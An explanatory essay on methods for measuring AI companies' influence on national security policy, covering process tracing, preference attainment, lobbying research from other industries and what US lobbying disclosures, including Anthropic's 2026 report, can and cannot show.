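# Measuring AI Companies' Influence on National Security Policy

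## What would count as influence on national security policy?

AI companies take part in making the national security policies that affect them by lobbying legislators, meeting ministers and agency heads, answering official requests for comment and selling to armed forces. Governments often end up with policies close to what one company or another asked for. Researchers who study corporate influence try to work out how much of that resemblance the companies caused. Political scientists have asked the same question about farmers, oil companies and other lobbies for decades, and most of the methods in use come from their work.

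Events in July 2026 show the difficulty. In mid-July, Anthropic urged Washington to tighten export controls, the government limits on selling sensitive goods abroad (here mainly advanced AI chips to China). It argued that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). About a week later, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The company and the government were now making the same complaint, on a matter that Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, described as having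 "real national security implications".

Anthropic may have influenced Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot. A company is well placed to notice who is harvesting its model's answers, and officials could have learned of the problem from Anthropic. But Moonshot had also just released Kimi K3, which brought the subject front-page coverage, and an administration worried about China might have made the accusation whatever Anthropic said. Proof that Anthropic supplied the facts behind the accusation would show that it influenced the accusation, but would leave open whether it influenced export policy.

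### Influence as a difference

Influence here means the difference, Y₁ − Y₀, between the policy a government adopted after a company's efforts (Y₁) and the policy the same government would have adopted in the same circumstances without those efforts (Y₀). Anyone can look up Y₁, but Y₀ is a counterfactual that nobody can observe, so every method described below is a way of guessing at it.

People loosely use "influence" to describe access, effort, agreement and preference attainment. These are easier to see than influence itself but mean less, because a company can score high on all four without changing anything. Access is the opportunity to put a case to officials, through meetings, calls, dinners, advisory seats or former colleagues, but an official can listen politely and do the opposite. Effort is the money and staff time a company spends. Agreement means only that executives and officials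 think alike. Preference attainment is how closely a policy matches what a company asked for, whatever the reason.

This definition is narrower than some. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008), a standard guide to the methods, starts from a definition of influence as a causal relation between an actor's preferences and the outcome. Under that definition, an industry has influence when a government spares it for fear of losing its investment, even if no one lobbied. Political scientists call this structural power. Excluding it is a real loss, because a government that wants a strong domestic AI industry has reasons to please it without being asked. But AI companies are usually accused of steering policy through their own efforts, and the narrower definition fits that accusation.

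The rival hypothesis is independent government reasoning, meaning that officials reached the judgment from their own information and aims and would have reached it without company advocacy. This is also a causal claim about Y₀, the unobserved outcome without that advocacy, so thin evidence of lobbying is not enough to establish it.

The relevant policies are export controls, defence procurement, national AI strategies and the oversight of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems). The companies are the developers of those models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), the chip makers, above all Nvidia, and the defence contractors. These companies want different things. A developer that fears Chinese competition can gain from a chip ban that takes away a chip maker's customers, while a contractor may care mostly about what the armed forces buy. When a White House official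 said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips, Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

Some part of the industry will get what it wanted from almost any decision, so that outcome alone is weak evidence of influence. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes with approval the economist Roger Noll's argument that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

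### Why a match does not show capture

Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than influence. Carpenter and Moss define it as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interest, by the intent and action of the industry itself. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Evidence that an industry benefits from a rule is, in their words, "deeply insufficient", because bureaucratic drift, coincidence, a mistake, or a sound public policy that happens to suit the firms could produce the same result. They concede that this standard will miss some real capture, but they think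 false diagnoses are far more common.

Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate attorney, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars cited the letter for generations as proof that railroads had captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one interested observer expected this to happen. Likewise, a technology lobbyist's boast of influence does not prove that the influence exists.

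*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), a chapter of the same book, offers the most useful standard here, which is that a correlation between agency decisions and what the regulated industry wanted is not enough to show capture. Several generations of research had found such correlations, but few of those studies could show that capture explained them. The correlation might instead reflect ordinary representation, or a public interest that coincides with the industry's on the point at issue. The second explanation is plausible in national security. Limiting China's access to advanced chips, for example, could serve both American security and Anthropic's market position, in which case the company's gain would not be evidence of why the government acted.

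Influence can exist without capture, as when a company persuades officials of something true and useful. Influence is also easier to investigate than capture, because one can study it without first settling what the public interest requires, which is notoriously hard to do. Carpenter, in an essay for ProMarket, suggests statutory intent as a possible benchmark, but security statutes tend to leave officials wide discretion. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, says that people on the left see capture in weak laws and people on the right see it in strict ones. AI companies have been accused of capture on both grounds.

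### Three ways of measuring, and what each misses

Dür sorts the research into three approaches. In one of them, process tracing, a researcher follows a single decision step by step, looking for the evidence that each rival explanation predicts. A well-known example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Cowles relied on the group's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in the decisions, and the timing. Process tracing allows a researcher who knows one case well to weigh several explanations against each other. But if lobbying took place in private, the researcher will find a gap in the evidence and may wrongly conclude that there was no influence. Interviews are a poor way to fill such gaps, because lobbyists exaggerate their impact and officials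 answer with what two other scholars, quoted by Dür, call "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence".

Secrecy makes influence on national security policy harder to measure because it can hide both a company's influence and evidence that a decision was made for other reasons. For example, the public record will not show a private dinner between executives and officials, or a classified assessment that may have settled the matter before the dinner took place.

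In the attributed influence approach, researchers ask people, usually by survey, who they think had influence. This is cheap and covers every channel of influence at once, because respondents can consider whatever they know about. But it measures reputation. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain that the other side has the power. Expert observers tend to repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

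Preference attainment compares outcomes with what each actor wanted. In a version that Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz used on European legislation, influence is the distance between a group's ideal and the government's initial position, minus the distance between that ideal and the final position. For example, on a scale of chip restrictions from 0 (none) to 10 (a total ban), a company wants 8, and the agency starts at 4 and finishes at 7. The company's influence score is |8 − 4| − |8 − 7| = 3, even if an intelligence report caused the agency's entire shift.

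The measure can also understate a company's influence. Suppose the agency starts at 7, and a rival company lobbying for looser rules would have moved it to 3, but the first company's resistance limits the drop to 5. The score is now |8 − 7| − |8 − 5| = −2, though the company shifted the outcome two points in its favour. Political scientists call such resistance counteractive lobbying, and it is a serious possibility because chip makers and model developers are on opposite sides of export controls. A simple tally of successes also ignores how much each issue matters to the company, which may lose on 80 per cent of its requests but win on the 20 per cent it cared about.

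The great strength of preference attainment is that it can detect influence exerted entirely in secret. Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so researchers should combine them. He offers no rule for what to conclude when the two methods give different results. Researchers using either method can also start too late. If a company shaped a proposal before officials published it, the later record will show the proposal passing quietly, with hardly any lobbying.

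### The four tests of process tracing

Process tracing requires care in judging how much each piece of evidence proves. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sets out four tests, adapted from Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests classify evidence by whether it must be present if the claim is true and whether its presence is enough to establish the claim. The examples below are invented, and all concern the claim that a company got an agency to loosen a limit on chip exports.

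| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The chief executive dined with the responsible official a month before the decision |
| Hoop | Still in the running, not confirmed | Eliminated | The company made its request before the agency settled on the looser limit |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Weakened, not eliminated | The official who drafted the rule wrote in an internal memo that the company's objection changed the number |
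| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A complete set of dated drafts and correspondence in which the company's argument is the only new input before the agency reverses itself |

Much public argument about AI companies relies on straw-in-the-wind evidence, which can suggest influence but neither confirms it nor rules it out. BetterEvaluation, a reference site on evaluation methods, notes that doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, is rarely available in practice. Hoop tests, which a claim must pass to remain plausible, should be used more because they often require only the dates of events.

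The explanation that the government reached its policy independently has to go through the same tests. To pass one hoop test, officials must have had the relevant information before the company's pitch or got it from another source. An internal recommendation that predates any company contact and proposes the same measure for the government's own reasons would be smoking-gun evidence. An official's later statement that nobody swayed him is weak, straw-in-the-wind evidence.

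Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid, and in a 2019 addendum he points to newer work that replaces them with a sliding scale based on Bayes' rule. The odds on a claim after seeing some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio: the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. Suppose a meeting like the dinner had a 90 per cent chance of happening if the company swayed the decision, and an 80 per cent chance if it did not, because senior officials routinely meet the heads of large firms. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so the dinner should hardly change anyone's mind. The memo is much stronger evidence because it would be very unlikely to turn up if the company had made no difference.

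The addendum also reports Sherry Zaks's argument that rival explanations need not exclude each other. Officials might decide on their own to restrict chips and then take the exact threshold from a company. The investigator then has to ask who decided each part of the policy.

### What else could produce the match

Four other explanations come up again and again when a policy resembles a company's request.

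Officials and executives may share beliefs, for example that competition with China is the central issue in AI policy, but shared beliefs can also be a channel of influence. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), that industry can support people who already sincerely share its views, rather than pay anyone to change their mind. The company may then have helped an official into a position to influence policy without changing what the official believes. It helps to know what the official thought before the company took an interest.

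An outside event can push companies and government in the same direction at the same time. The release of Kimi K3 did this in July 2026. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that it squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026), carrying an AFP report, described a president under pressure to respond to Chinese models that many companies preferred to more expensive American ones. By September, when Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, described companies and government as increasingly concerned about distillation, both had been reacting to the same news for two months. Positions that either side took before the event are therefore better evidence of influence than anything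 they said afterward.

Companies also ask for what they expect to get. A firm that hears a rule is coming may endorse it to earn goodwill or to claim credit later. It will then have full preference attainment even though it had no influence on the rule. Dür notes that even interviews tend to elicit strategic positions rather than underlying preferences, and Wei and colleagues observe that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company's earlier or private positions are the best check on whether its stated position reflects what it wants.

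Finally, companies copy officials' language, since a firm that wants a contract or a favourable rule has good reason to write its submission in the government's vocabulary. The two documents will then resemble each other because the company borrowed from the state. In such cases, which draft came first matters more than how closely they resemble each other.

### What research on AI companies has measured so far

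In early work on the United States, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most interviewees came from think tanks, advocacy groups and universities, and they included one serving and one former congressional staffer. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13, followed by influence over academic research (10) and the management of information (9). As examples of agenda-setting, interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose an AI arms race with China, so the security argument was already part of the lobbying. Yet most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose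 AI amounted to capture at that time.

The figure of 15 out of 17 is a measure of attributed influence in Dür's sense. It counts the interviews in which interviewees treated a channel as important and doesn't measure how far any policy moved. It is also dated, because the interviews took place before most of the decisions that people argue about today.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and the revolving door (officials moving into industry jobs, or the reverse) to "ethics washing". They drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool that experts had collected as relevant to the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories sampled from three periods around the global AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The team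 counted 249 instances of the mechanisms and found none in 11 of the articles. "National interest" was among the arguments that most often accompanied the mechanisms.

The study's results depended strongly on the sample. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' pool and 3 per cent of the Reuters stories, while the revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 per cent, respectively. The coding also required judgment. Two annotators read each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then agreed on the final labels by consensus.

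The harder problem is that conduct can fit an entry on the list without showing that a company influenced policy. One entry, "government adopting industry framing", covers officials who repeat industry positions while diminishing others. Officials could do this because they already shared the industry's beliefs, or because a company had borrowed the framing from the government in the first place. Other entries, such as hyping a technology, describe company conduct and require no effect on policy. Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and does not try to quantify the extent of capture or its causes. But they also call capture an emergency, and a reader who remembers only the figure of 249 could easily take it for a measurement.

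Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, which gives little support to the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical material. The study did not measure how officials used the evidence they received.

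A catalogue of the mechanisms by which companies influence policy helps researchers decide where to look for evidence. The claim that "companies influence policy" is too vague to test, but if a particular company changed a particular threshold through a private meeting, there should be a calendar entry, a change between drafts and perhaps a memo. A catalogue can also establish that a channel exists and that companies use it. It can't be used to estimate how often the channel works, because it includes only attempts that someone noticed and lacks a matching list of equally strong attempts that failed. To estimate that, a researcher has to start from the decisions, including those that went against the companies, and work backwards.

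## What have studies of other industries found about lobbying and policy?

Political scientists who study other industries have worked backwards from decisions in this way, and their results suggest how much influence to expect before looking at any AI company. The largest American study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008), took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002 and followed each for about four years.

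The researchers sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving those that lobbied most the highest chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. The resulting sample included both a dispute over what Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing facilities and the fight over permanent normal trade relations with China. It also included lobbying failures in roughly their true proportion, which a collection of famous lobbying victories would leave out.

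### How often the richer side wins

The researchers grouped the people and organisations active on each issue into sides that wanted the same outcome. About 40 per cent of these advocates were government officials. The researchers then checked how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level allies in government (such as committee leaders) | 55 | 56% |
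| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Financial resources of associations | 64 | 55% |
| Number of members | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Financial resources of businesses | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| High-level allies in government (party leaders, the White House) | 31 | 45% |

None of these figures differs from 50 per cent by more than chance would explain. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the split would be more like 80 to 20, or at least 60 to 40. But with 64 issues, an observed 52 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 40 to 64 per cent, so the table rules out a decisive advantage from money but not a modest one.

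One reason for the even split is that a strong campaign on one side provokes a strong campaign on the other. In the China trade fight, the Democratic whips in the House, who organise the party's votes, worked closely with outside lobbyists against the bill. They lost to a side that had the support of the White House, three former presidents and much of American business. If each side's campaign shifts the chances by ten percentage points in its favour, the chances end up the same as if neither had lobbied, but either side would have reduced its chances by stopping. Because of this counteractive lobbying, a correlation of zero between spending and success does not prove that lobbying has no effect.

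Rich and poor organisations also tend to work together. Everyone on a side wins or loses together, so the wealth of any one member can't predict much. For example, telephone companies paid for a campaign to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax on phone bills, and consumer groups endorsed it. Nearly 100 groups backed the campaign, it had no organised opposition, and only two members of the House voted against the bill. The campaign still failed, because Senate leaders had other priorities and the budget surplus that made the tax cut affordable disappeared.

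One side rarely had far more resources than the other. The side seeking change had far more on 12 issues, and policy changed on five of them (42 per cent), about the same as the rate across all issues (41 per cent). The defenders of existing policy had far more on seven issues, and they kept the policy on six. These are small numbers, but they suggest that money is more useful for blocking policy change than for achieving it.

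The administration's position mattered more than any lobby's money. In a statistical model that also accounted for allies, opponents and resources, defenders of existing policy had an 88 per cent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 per cent chance when it was. Money still mattered. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources, relative to opponents, raised a defender's chance of success from 76 to 94 per cent and nearly doubled a challenger's, from 17 to 32 per cent.

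The model takes the administration's position as a given, so if a company had persuaded the White House to push for a change, the result would count as the White House's influence. The study is also limited because existing policy may already reflect decades of lobbying, as Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge, and because some issues never come up at all. They interviewed staff who mostly dealt with Congress, so the sample probably includes too few matters that an agency settled alone.

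Martin Gilens, another political scientist, found that the positions of a small set of powerful interest groups do help predict which policies the government adopts. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the two results are compatible because an entrenched top tier can usually get its way even if the spending on each side of an issue cancels out. If so, a company's standing would predict policy better than its budget would. This would not show that its standing caused the policy, since the top groups may be there partly because governments already favoured them.

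### Why lobbying can pay when it rarely works

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) gives a good reason to doubt the common argument that companies would not spend so much on lobbying if it did not work. Kang studied every proposal on energy companies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, except those in spending bills. She compared the text of bill sections to divide 445 bills into 538 separate policies, then tracked each policy across bills. A solar tax credit that failed in an energy bill but later passed as part of the bank bailout could therefore be counted as a success.

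Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies, or 8.4 per cent, but none of the 78 on which no major energy coalition lobbied. Lobbying may not explain this difference, because companies have little reason to spend money on proposals that have no chance of passing. To separate the effect of lobbying from the choice of what to lobby on, Kang built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) decide how much to spend on each policy. They weigh what they stand to gain, how likely the policy is to pass anyway, and what the other coalitions will do. Kang also had to estimate how each coalition divided its money among the policies, because companies disclose only their total spending.

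She estimates that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. At the central estimate, lobbying would change the outcome for about one policy in 2,000. When both sides lobbied, they cancelled out about 20 per cent of each other's effects. Competition therefore explains only part of the small result, which is mostly due to the small effect of each extra dollar.

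Yet Kang estimates that lobbying returns an average of 137 to 152 per cent, depending on the coalition, because the policies are worth so much. The average policy was worth about $800 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $290,000 on each one it lobbied over. If that spending raised the chance of the result the coalition wanted by 0.09 percentage points, the expected gain was 0.0009 × $800 million, or $720,000. Subtracting the spending leaves an expected profit of $430,000, nearly one and a half times the outlay, even though the lobbying would almost never change the outcome. A large lobbying budget therefore shows that a company has a lot at stake, but it is a poor measure of how often the company succeeds.

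In Kang's main model, opposing a policy was much more effective than supporting it. A coalition that spent $3 million with no rivals could raise a policy's chances of enactment by at most 0.05 percentage points, or lower them by at most 1.2. The estimate for opposition is imprecise, and Kang notes that the gap may disappear under a different formula for how spending affects enactment. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a similar result from research on a 2009 American climate bill, where lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain.

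Kang's numbers depend on her model, which fits some of the data poorly. For example, it predicts that about 5 per cent of the policies with no lobbying would pass, when none did. She could not observe what most policies were worth to the companies, though her average estimate for renewable energy, $770 million, is close to the average of $736 million that Congress authorised in policies with a stated sum. More important, she takes the list of proposals as given, so her method can't detect the effect of a company that stops a bill from being written or writes part of it. She warns against concluding that policy would be much the same if lobbying were banned, or that the result holds outside energy.

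### Comments on draft regulations

Researchers can see the early stages better in regulation, because American agencies usually publish a draft, invite public comments and then publish the final rule. They can compare the two versions and see who asked for the changes. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this for more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but showed no such tendency for other kinds of groups.

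This comes closer to measuring influence than matching a policy to a wish list does, because the government's starting position is on record. The weak point is that businesses may ask for changes an agency would have made anyway, perhaps because a draft contained an obvious mistake. They may also send better information. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If agencies respond to good evidence and businesses have more of it, businesses' comments do have influence, but that influence need not be capture.

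Later work gives reasons to be careful about what counts as a response. Love, whose study Tran and colleagues summarise, analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to protect themselves, because a rule is easier to defend in court if the agency has answered its critics. An agency that discusses a company's submission at length in an official document may therefore be preparing to reject it.

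Love's figure is not a failure rate for lobbying, because a company that likes a draft will ask the agency to leave it alone, and an unchanged text is then what it wanted. The other third does not measure success either, since a change that follows a comment may have had another cause. Tran and colleagues report that computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at most a weak link between the changes people ask for and the rules that agencies adopt. The evidence on rulemaking is mixed, and both the positive and the negative findings leave out whatever companies said before the draft appeared.

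### Access, connections and gifts

It is much easier to show that money and connections help people get access to policymakers. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman showed this for donations in a randomised experiment published in 2016. A political organisation tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and local members who had donated to political campaigns. It told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

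Random assignment rules out the usual alternative explanation, that politicians meet donors because they already agree with them. No other study in this section has such a clean design. However, the study measured only who attended the meeting, not whether anyone changed a vote or a bill afterwards. The visitors were also individual donors rather than corporate executives.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Luis Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24 per cent. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. The lobbyists' skills and knowledge had not changed overnight, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

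The price clients pay for a connection doesn't show how much it affects policy. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, the side with more former officials among its lobbyists won on 55 per cent of issues, which is indistinguishable from chance. Clients may be overpaying, or they may be buying early warning of officials' plans, which is valuable even to a company that can't change them. They may also be making the kind of bet that Kang describes, where a tiny improvement in the odds is worth the fee. *The Market for Political Influence* lists many other findings that political connections benefit firms, including higher stock valuations and more government contracts, but points out that most such research looks at one channel at a time. A firm with good connections usually lobbies and donates as well, so it is hard to tell which of these produced the benefit.

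Companies can also act through organisations that appear to be independent. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues examined this in *Hall of Mirrors*, using data on federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 and on grants from corporate foundations to non-profits. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comment.

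The timing of the grants suggests that companies weren't simply giving to groups that had always agreed with them, since those groups would have no particular reason to start commenting soon after the money arrived. But a company might give to a group because it expects the group to become active on an issue, in which case the grant would precede the comment without causing it. The finding about regulators is the weakest as evidence of influence on policy, because it concerns the agency's discussion of a rule, and Love found that agencies can discuss a comment at length without changing anything.

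An official who hears the same argument from an AI company, a think tank and a university may believe that three independent sources agree, even when the company funds the other two. A researcher who also treats them as independent may wrongly conclude that the government would have heard the argument without the company.

### Whose preferences predict foreign policy

Most of this research concerns domestic policy. The best-known study of foreign policy, Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page's *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005), used surveys from three decades to compare the views of American policymakers with those of business leaders, experts, labour leaders and the general public. Earlier researchers had often tested one of these groups at a time. Analysing them together lets researchers test whether, for example, business opinion still predicts officials' opinion after allowing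 for what experts think.

Internationally oriented business leaders were the strongest and most consistent predictor of policy, followed by experts, who may themselves have been influenced by business. Labour had less effect, and the public had considerably less except under particular conditions. The pattern largely held for economic, military and diplomatic questions, with some differences between the House, the Senate and the executive branch.

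Jacobs and Page describe this as influence, but correlated preferences are not enough to establish it. Officials and business leaders read the same news and often have similar educations and careers, so they could reach the same view separately. Jacobs and Page also tested whether a group's earlier views predicted officials' later ones. This helps to rule out that business leaders were following the officials, but it does not rule out a common cause that reached business leaders first. The surveys recorded what business leaders and officials thought, but not what business leaders did about their views or what the government decided, so the data could not show whether any company's efforts changed a policy.

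*Corporate Political Power and US Foreign Policy, 1981-2002* (Luther-Davies, Doniec and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the US government adopted each of 295 proposed foreign policy changes within four years, using a dataset that Gilens had built. The positions of business interest groups predicted adoption when considered alone, but not once the researchers added the positions of the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy-discussion group that brings together executives, academics and current and former officials. The Council's positions strongly predicted adoption, with odds 13.8 times higher when its senior figures strongly favoured a change than when they strongly opposed it. A proposal with a 20 per cent chance of adoption under strong opposition would have about a 78 per cent chance with strong support.

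Luther-Davies and colleagues see the Council as a channel for corporate power, since corporations help to fund it and executives sit on its board. If they are right, the apparent influence of business groups may have disappeared from the results only because the Council's position already reflected what business wanted. But the results could also mean that the researchers measured what the government's own foreign policy experts thought, which would explain why the government often agreed. The Council is full of people who have made foreign policy or soon will, and President Reagan alone appointed 31 of its members when he took office. To establish the Council's position, the researchers gave particular weight to senior figures who had worked in federal agencies.

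The study also found that business groups seldom took positions on foreign policy. Of all the pairings of a business group with a foreign policy question, the group took a position in 4.9 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for other questions. The foreign policy rate varied widely by subject. It was 22.1 per cent on trade but only 0.4 per cent on Central America, where the questions mainly concerned civil war and American intervention. Export controls on AI chips are a security measure, but they directly affect companies' sales, so trade is probably the better comparison.

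### What carries over to AI and security policy

Lobbying budgets are easy to look up, but these studies suggest giving them little weight. If the side that spends more wins 52 per cent of the time, learning which side spent more should raise its estimated chance of winning only from 50 to 52 per cent. Evidence of access deserves more caution than it usually gets, because it is well established that money and connections help people gain access to policymakers, but much less clear how that access affects policy.

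The advantage of defending existing policy should carry over too, though a company can lose it when new export controls take effect. A chip maker that opposes a new restriction is defending the status quo, but once the restriction is in force, it has to campaign for change, which is usually harder. If it then gets the restriction loosened, that is surprising enough to need an explanation, and the work of Baumgartner and colleagues suggests first checking whether the administration already wanted to loosen it.

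Other parts of the research apply poorly to national security policy. Lobbying Congress often fails partly because a proposal has to get past committees, two chambers and the president, and opponents need to stop it only once. An administration can tighten or loosen many export controls by regulation, without a vote in Congress. With so few people to persuade, a single successful meeting could matter far more than the averages for Congress suggest, but one senior official with firm views could also make years of lobbying ineffective. The average effect of lobbying might be no larger in security policy than in energy policy, but individual cases are likely to vary more.

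Secrecy removes much of the evidence these studies relied on. Researchers can compare draft and final rules only when an agency publishes a draft, and the law that requires agencies to invite comments exempts military and foreign affairs functions. Studying more security decisions would not solve this, because the same evidence would be missing from every case.

Kang could average over hundreds of energy policies, but the government makes only a handful of decisions about which AI chips China may buy, each under different conditions. An average can still provide a starting estimate for such a decision, and on this evidence that estimate should be that a company's lobbying probably did not change the result. A dated memo or a revealing change between drafts could overturn it.

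## What do lobbying disclosures show about AI companies since 2023?

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies to file quarterly reports on their lobbying, known as lobbying disclosures. People who say that AI companies are gaining power in Washington often cite the spending figures in these reports. The reports are good evidence that a company lobbied on a subject in a particular quarter, but not of how hard it lobbied on that subject. Companies also don't have to report what they asked for or whether they got it.

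### Who has to report, and what

Under the Act, a lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a paying client or employer and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A lobbying contact is a communication about law or policy with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or one of certain executive officials. Research and planning for such contacts also count towards the 20 per cent.

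According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. These thresholds took effect in January 2025 and change with inflation every four years. The large AI companies spend many times these amounts, so the 20 per cent test matters more for them, because many people who talk to officials fall below it and are not listed as lobbyists.

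A registered company reports every quarter, within about three weeks of the quarter's end. It gives one figure for all its lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It uses codes for the general subjects it lobbied on, such as DEF for defence, and lists specific issues and bill numbers under each. It also names its lobbyists and the agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted.

The expense figure is a good-faith estimate. It includes fees to outside lobbying firms, lobbying work by employees who aren't lobbyists, and the share of trade association dues that pays for lobbying. Companies may use definitions from tax law instead, which also cover lobbying of state governments and campaigns aimed at the public. Two companies' totals are therefore strictly comparable only if both used the same method.

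Companies and their listed lobbyists also file contribution reports twice a year. These cover donations of $200 or more to federal candidates, party committees and politicians' own fundraising committees. They also cover gifts to presidential inaugural committees and payments for events that honour officials.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act's list of executive officials omits many people who shape national security policy. It covers the president, the vice-president, White House staff, political appointees, and military officers from one-star rank upwards, but generally not career civil servants, however senior. A company could brief the career official who drafts an export rule, or the colonel who decides what an AI system must do, without making a lobbying contact under the Act.

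### Anthropic's report for spring 2026

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is a useful example because the company was then in conflict with two parts of the government. It was fighting the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to its models going offline.

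Anthropic listed 25 different issues under seven issue codes: computer industry, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy and labour. It repeated 18 of those issues under defence.

One of the 18 reads, in part, "DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy". DOW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) called these topics the heart of their dispute. Readers who followed the news can guess what Anthropic wanted, but the lobbying report doesn't include its position.

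Five of the issues mention export controls: a general entry on export controls and distillation, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports, two House bills (the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act), and the annual defence authorisation bill. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips for China and was also negotiating with the Commerce Department over the controls on its own models. The phrase "export controls" covers both subjects, so an entry could refer to a request for more restrictions or for fewer.

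Anthropic also listed two Senate bills on military AI, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. It described its interest in the first as "matters related to Artificial Intelligence", which adds almost nothing to the title. Under House guidance, a bill number is not enough, and an entry must by itself inform the public of the specific issue.

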